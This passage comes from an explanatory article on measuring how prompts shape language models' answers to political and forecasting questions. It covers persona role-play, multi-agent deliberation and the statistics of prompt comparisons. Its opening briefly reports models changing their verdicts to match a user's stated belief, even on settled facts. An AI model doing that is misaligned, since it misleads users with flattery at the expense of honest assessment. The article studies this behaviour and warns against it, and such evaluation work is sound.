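The explicit instructions had a much larger effect. The prompt asked the model to give the user one-sided evidence. A model can do that and still give its own verdict, but the verdict often changed too, even on settled facts. One model was told to support the belief that gravity doesn't make objects fall. It answered yes and explained that general relativity describes gravity as curved space-time rather than a force, which is roughly right but doesn't support the answer.

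Adas and colleagues found that medium and high reasoning effort gave similar results in the three models with adjustable effort. The share of answers that followed the prompt differed between the two settings by at most about 2 percentage points on any topic when the prompt gave explicit instructions, and by up to 7 when it only stated a belief. The reported p-values imply that these figures also include the three models without an effort setting, which would make any real difference look about half as large. The study didn't test the adjustable models with reasoning off, so the results don't show whether some reasoning is better than none.

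### Role-play

A persona prompt changes what the user is asking for. With the prompt "You are a tenants' lawyer. Should the city cap rents?", the user is requesting the answer a tenants' lawyer would give. The model may say yes only because it is following instructions, so its answer should not be read as its best assessment of the policy.

*PoliticsBench* tested eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and finally the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. Graders rated how firmly each response committed to a position, from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 3.08 for a plain question about the topic to 4.47 in the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 in the third stage.

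Role-play made the models state positions more firmly but hardly changed their overall political lean. From the first stage to the last, their lean shifted by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Grok shifted the most, moving 8.44 points to the right.

The positions are firmer partly because of the questions. In the third stage, the researchers ask what is "non-negotiable", so a model has to commit to something to answer. Answers in later stages were also more sensitive to paraphrasing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the values belong to the model or to the character it is playing, and suggest varying how much detail the prompt gives about the character.

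### Group discussion

Researchers can also have several copies of a model discuss a question before each one gives its position. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested whether this improves answers on disputed issues, using a measure from research on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a policy. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "tenants need security", and ranks several policies. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how well the two fit together across the group:

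$$\text{DRI} = 1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here *n_p* is the number of pairs of participants, *ρ(C_i, C_j)* is the rank correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations, and *ρ(P_i, P_j)* is the correlation between their policy rankings. Suppose two residents' ratings correlate at 0.6 but their rankings at only 0.1. They have similar concerns but want different policies, and their DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, their DRI becomes 0.8. Two people who disagree about both, with correlations of −0.6 and −0.5, also score 0.8. The index is therefore higher when people's positions match their concerns, whether or not they agree with each other.

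The paper gives the index a range of −1 to 1, but the printed formula can go as low as −3 when two people rate the considerations identically but rank the policies in opposite orders.

Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 12 topics from real assemblies and 11 model configurations. In a third of the runs, the agents took the survey twice without discussion, as a control. In another third, they got a basic instruction to deliberate. In the rest, they were also told to give reasons, consider other views and avoid premature consensus. Each discussion had two rounds.

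With the detailed instructions, discussion raised the DRI by about 0.029 more than the control did, compared with a gain of about 0.099 in the human assemblies. The models' gain was statistically significant after correction (p = 0.015), but the confidence interval that accounts for the small number of topics includes zero (−0.004 to 0.076). The effect was largest, about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, although results for single topics are uncertain. The models scored almost as high as people on an automated measure of discussion quality (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4), so a polite and well-argued transcript is little evidence that the discussion improved reasoning.

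The models' survey answers were also much more alike than people's at the start, with an average distance between participants of 6.5 for models and 18.8 for people. Discussion brought people slightly closer together and moved models slightly further apart. The models' similarity makes the DRI gains hard to compare, because five agents with identical answers would score a perfect 1 before any discussion, and near-identical agents may have little room to improve.

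Flechtner tried to fix this with personas. A program sorted real participants into five groups by how they had rated the considerations, and a language model wrote a description of each group's outlook. Five agents then each adopted one of these outlooks in 60 discussions on three topics. The personas raised the distance between agents to 27.7, well above the human level, but didn't improve the DRI.

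| Change after discussion | People | Agents with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| Agreement on policies | +0.104 | −0.008 (not significant) |
| DRI | +0.099 | −0.058 (not significant) |

People moved closer to each other on both considerations and policies, while the language model agents moved closer only on considerations. Flechtner concludes that models tend to adjust their considerations to fit the policies they prefer. The figures don't establish that, since the agents' considerations could have converged simply because they had all read the same discussion.

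The persona prompt may also have prevented the change the study was meant to detect. It included the instruction "Adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the surveys and the discussion, so an agent that kept its policy ranking after hearing a good objection was following instructions. In a fairer test, the prompt would instruct agents to start from the assigned outlook and revise their ranking if another participant gave them a good reason.

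## How should a comparison of prompting methods be run?

A study comparing chain-of-thought, self-critique and persona prompts with a direct prompt needs two kinds of societal question. Researchers can use forecasting questions to measure accuracy and calibration, and disputed questions such as "Should the city cap rents?" to measure consistency, argument quality and faithfulness.

### Drawing the questions

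Researchers should compile a long list of issues from bills, ballot measures and real users' queries, sort it by topic, and draw issues at random within each topic. If they write down whatever issues come to mind, they will mostly pick famous ones, which appear most often in models' training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling.

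Half of the disputed questions should propose something the left usually supports, such as a rent cap, and half something the right usually supports, such as stricter voter ID. Researchers can classify the proposals using parties' voting records, to keep their own politics from affecting the choice. Each question also needs a reversed version, such as "Should the city reject the proposed rent cap?" Without it, a model that tends to say yes would look left-wing on half of the questions and right-wing on the other half. The study can also measure consistency as the share of questions on which the model's two verdicts support the same side.

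The researcher should also reverse a random half of the forecasting questions, so that "yes" becomes "no". Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus and found that the models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If most of the events in a test don't happen, a prompt that lowers every probability will look like better reasoning.

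### Writing the prompts

| Method | One of its five wordings |
|---|---|
| Direct | "Give only your forecast." |
| Chain-of-thought | "Think step by step, then give your forecast." |
| Self-critique | "Draft a forecast, list its weakest points, then revise it." |
| Persona | "You are an experienced policy analyst. Give only your forecast." |

Each prompting method should be tested with several wordings, because a result from a single wording may be due to that wording rather than the method. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes tuning a prompt for one model and dataset from testing a claim that evidence could refute, such as the claim that step-by-step instructions improve accuracy. If that claim is meant to cover step-by-step instructions in general, it should hold for more than one wording of them.

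The researcher should test all 20 wordings on every question with every model. If the persona prompt were tested on different questions from the direct prompt, it might score higher only because its questions were easier. The self-critique prompt gives the model a second attempt as well as a critique, so the researcher should add a control that asks for a second draft without a critique.

Every prompt should end with the same formatting instruction, such as "Finish with 'Forecast: X%'." The first of the Wharton School's prompting reports shows that this instruction can affect results more than the prompting method does.

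### Choosing a pass mark

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they told the model how to format its answer. The table shows the percentage-point gain in questions passed when the prompt included that instruction.

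| Pass mark | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 attempts | +12.1 | +8.6 |
| Right in at least 90 | +10.1 | +5.6 (not significant) |
| Right in at least 51 | −1.5 (not significant) | +1.5 (not significant) |

The instruction seems to have made right answers more repeatable without helping the models answer more questions correctly. Researchers should choose the pass mark before seeing the data, based on how people will use the model, because choosing it afterwards would let them report either a large benefit or none. The strictest mark suits tasks where no error is acceptable, and the 51 per cent mark suits someone who will ask many times and take the majority answer. For someone who asks once, the right measure is the plain average over all attempts.

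Meincke and colleagues also say that neither model significantly beat random guessing at the strictest mark, but they set the score for guessing at 25 per cent, which is too high. Somebody guessing among four options would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row, so guessing would score close to zero at that mark.

The other two prompts began with "Please answer" and "I order you to answer". On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was up to 61 points higher with "please" and up to 63 points higher with "I order you", so a test of politeness on one question could have found a large effect in either direction. Over all 198 questions, the differences nearly cancelled out.

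### How many questions?

The researcher compares prompts within each question, by subtracting the direct prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score on the same question and averaging these differences. Hard questions raise both scores, so most of the effect of difficulty cancels out. The number of questions required is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

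Here *σ_D* is the standard deviation of the differences and *δ* is the smallest gain worth detecting. The two *z* values are 1.96 for a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and 0.84 for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. A typical standard deviation in the prompt tests by Schoenegger and colleagues was 0.12. To detect a gain of 0.01, the study therefore needs

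$$n = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.12}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}130$$

independent questions. With 100 questions, it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.034 or more.

A study that gave each prompt different questions would need far more of them. Individual Brier scores in the same data had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an unpaired study would need about 4,000 questions per prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a smaller but still large benefit across 40 comparisons between models, where pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

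The estimate of 1,130 questions is rough, because the standard deviation of the differences ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 depending on the prompt. It tends to be larger for prompts that change the forecasts more. The number needed could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,300, so the researcher should run a small pilot first.

Testing many prompts raises the requirement again. If 37 prompts are all useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5 per cent level is

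$$1-0.95^{37} \approx 0.85$$

Half of these false positives would make a prompt look harmful. The chance that at least one useless prompt looks helpful is 61 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 37 prompts, this raises the number of questions needed from 1,130 to about 2,360. The study here makes only three comparisons with the direct prompt, so it needs about 1,510.

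A comparison of prompting methods can use fewer disputed questions because the differences of interest are larger. If two methods differ in consistency on a quarter of the questions, 300 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 9 percentage points.

Many published comparisons fall short of this standard. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard had too few questions to detect a gap of the size shown with 80 per cent power. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

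The usual formula for the margin of error can fail on small subgroups. If a model answers all 20 questions about housing law correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84 to 100 per cent. In the paper's simulations, 95 per cent intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time, even with 100 questions.

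### Repeats and extra models

A researcher might hope to get by with 100 questions by asking each of them 15 times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of the formula that shows why this usually fails:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The term *ω²* measures how much the true effect varies from question to question. The other two terms are the random variation in each prompt's answers, divided by the number of repeats *K*. Increasing *K* shrinks these two terms but doesn't change *ω²*.

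In the example above, the total variance is 0.12², or 0.0144. If two-thirds of it comes from differences between questions, asking each question ten times would reduce the number of questions needed from 1,130 to about 790, and no number of repeats could reduce it below about 750.

Repeating each question helps more when a model's answers to the same question vary more between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation is usually larger than the variation between questions when two models are compared on the same questions. On a set of 164 coding problems, pairing results by question and averaging over repeats lowered the smallest detectable gap from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The pilot should therefore include repeats, to show which kind of variation is larger. But even a perfect measurement on 164 questions gives little information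 about performance on other questions.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment on 36 programming tasks with 13 repeats each, or 468 pairs per model. Those pairs carried as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome. The paper concludes that its statistical power depends on the 36 tasks.

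Adding models has a similar limit because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *M* models all correlate at *ρ*, the models are worth

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The errors of the three models that Spiro tested correlated at 0.77, so together they count as about 1.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 on numerical estimates, which makes 30 models worth about 1.65. These are correlations between errors, while a prompt study depends on how strongly the *effects* of a prompt correlate across models. That correlation may be lower, and the pilot can measure it. Several models are still worth testing because they show whether a prompt that helps one also helps others.

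Questions can also duplicate each other. Ten forecasts about rent caps in ten cities share most of their background, so a prompt that helps with one will probably help with the others. If each issue has *m* questions and the prompt's effects on them correlate at *ρ*, the required number of questions grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten questions per issue and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the study would need about 4,230 questions instead of 1,510. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how large the effect can be with 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the model's score between draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

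Researchers can allow for this by calculating clustered standard errors, which treat each issue rather than each question as the independent unit. Miller found that these can be three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But they are unreliable when a test covers only a few issues. Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software project and calculated 95 per cent intervals by resampling projects. The intervals never contained the true score, because a sample from one project contains no information about how projects differ. The study should therefore use one forecasting question per issue where possible.

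With 1,510 questions, 20 wordings, three models and two runs of each, the study collects 181,200 forecasts.

### Threats and remedies

| Threat | How it could mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data contains the answers | Every prompt gets the question right, which hides real differences | Use events that resolve after the training data ends |
| The researcher tunes prompts on the test questions | A lucky wording looks like a good one | Choose the wordings on separate issues, then freeze them |
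| The analysis drops refusals | A prompt looks better because the model skips hard questions | Score a refusal as a 50 per cent forecast and report how many there were |
| Longer answers win higher grades | Self-critique wins by adding text | Give graders texts with the same word limit |
| Graders know which prompt produced a text | They reward the method they expect to win | Remove giveaways and shuffle the texts |
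| The test differs from real use | The result doesn't hold for ordinary users | Keep default settings and repeat a sample in the consumer app |

*Training data.* Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked into the training data if all three models gave the right answer with more than 95 per cent confidence. This applied to 27.1 per cent of the questions. Without them, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242. The human forecasters' score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, which suggests that the filter removed some questions that were simply easy. Filtering afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for using new events. Leaked questions also make the difference between prompts look smaller. If 27 per cent of the questions show no difference, a gain of 0.01 on the rest will be measured as about 0.007.

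If a researcher tunes a prompt by trying ten useless wordings on 50 questions and keeping the best, that wording will look roughly 0.02 better than the direct prompt by luck alone, which is twice the gain the study is trying to detect. Testing it on new questions will expose this, but only if they aren't versions of the tuning questions. Qiu first separated pilot from test problems within each difficulty level, and later found that most of the pilot's original questions had reached the test set in an easier or harder version. The researcher should therefore split the questions by issue, so that if a rent cap in Boston is used for tuning, a rent cap in Cambridge isn't used for testing.

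*Refusals.* Of the 419 forecasts missing from the first study by Schoenegger and colleagues, 38 per cent came from one prompt, which allowed the model to abstain. Suppose a model's Brier score averages 0.10 on 60 easy questions and 0.35 on 40 hard ones, or 0.20 overall. If a prompt leads the model to refuse the hard questions, dropping them from the analysis improves its score to 0.10. Counting each refusal as a 50 per cent forecast gives 0.16, which still rewards the prompt for avoiding bad guesses, but much less.

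The four methods produce very different texts to grade, and the direct prompt produces no argument at all. So on disputed questions, the researcher can record the verdict and then send the same follow-up in every conversation, such as "Make your case in 150 words." Graders see only the reply to that follow-up. The reply can still reveal a persona ("As a policy analyst, I..."), so someone should delete such phrases first. To check that the grading is blind, the graders should also guess which of the four prompts produced each text. If they are right much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

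A model grader can share the tested model's mistakes even when the prompt is hidden. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models used as graders also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. People should therefore grade a sample of texts from every prompt, so that the researcher can check whether the model grader favours one of the prompts.

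Under 10 per cent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise is an easy mistake to make. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, but the researcher can no longer reduce the noise by averaging repeats.

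### Reporting the results

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Measure | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Self-critique | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: Brier score, lower is better | 0.182 | 0.171 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Calibration: expected calibration error, lower is better | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Consistency: same verdict on the reversed question | 74% | 73% | 62% | 72% |
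| Argument quality: blind rubric score out of 100 | 55 | 60 | 66 | 57 |
| Faithfulness: trace mentions a hint that changed the verdict | No trace | 52% | 47% | No trace |
| Stance: change in support for left-wing proposals | Baseline | +1 point | −1 point | +6 points |
| Refusals | 2% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

With 1,510 forecasts, a prompt's Brier score has to differ from the direct prompt's by about 0.007 for the difference to be significant, so only the chain-of-thought prompt clearly improved accuracy. Self-critique produced the best arguments but the least consistent verdicts. The published table should give a margin of error for every difference and show the same figures separately for left-wing and right-wing proposals.

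A single combined score would be easier to use for someone who has to choose one prompt. It would also require fewer tests. Comparing four qualities across three pairs of prompts takes 12 tests, which have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the prompts have no effect and the tests are independent. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that several flawed measures of one ability can together estimate it better than any of them alone.

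That argument applies to measures of the same thing, but accuracy and argument quality are different. Suppose the researcher converts accuracy to a score out of 100 by subtracting the Brier score from 1 and multiplying by 100, then averages it with consistency and argument quality.

| Prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Direct | 70.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 72.0 |
| Self-critique | 70.1 |
| Persona | 70.2 |

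Self-critique and the direct prompt get similar overall scores, although one produces much better arguments and the other much steadier verdicts. The improvement in accuracy, which took 1,510 questions to detect, adds less than 0.4 points to the chain-of-thought prompt's overall score because Brier scores vary little on this scale. Stretching the scale would make the ranking depend on how far it was stretched. Faithfulness has to be left out because two of the prompts produce no reasoning trace.

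A combined score can also measure something unintended. Kearns found that a single general ability extracted from many benchmark results often reflects little more than model size. In a comparison of prompts, a combined score could similarly reflect answer length if longer answers score better on several measures at once.

Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, though they accept that combining several measures of one concept can help when no single measure is adequate. This study should therefore average over wordings and repeats within each row but not across rows. The researcher can avoid most of the multiple-testing problem by naming one main measure in advance. Someone who wants forecasts should then choose the chain-of-thought prompt, while a student preparing for a debate might reasonably prefer self-critique.
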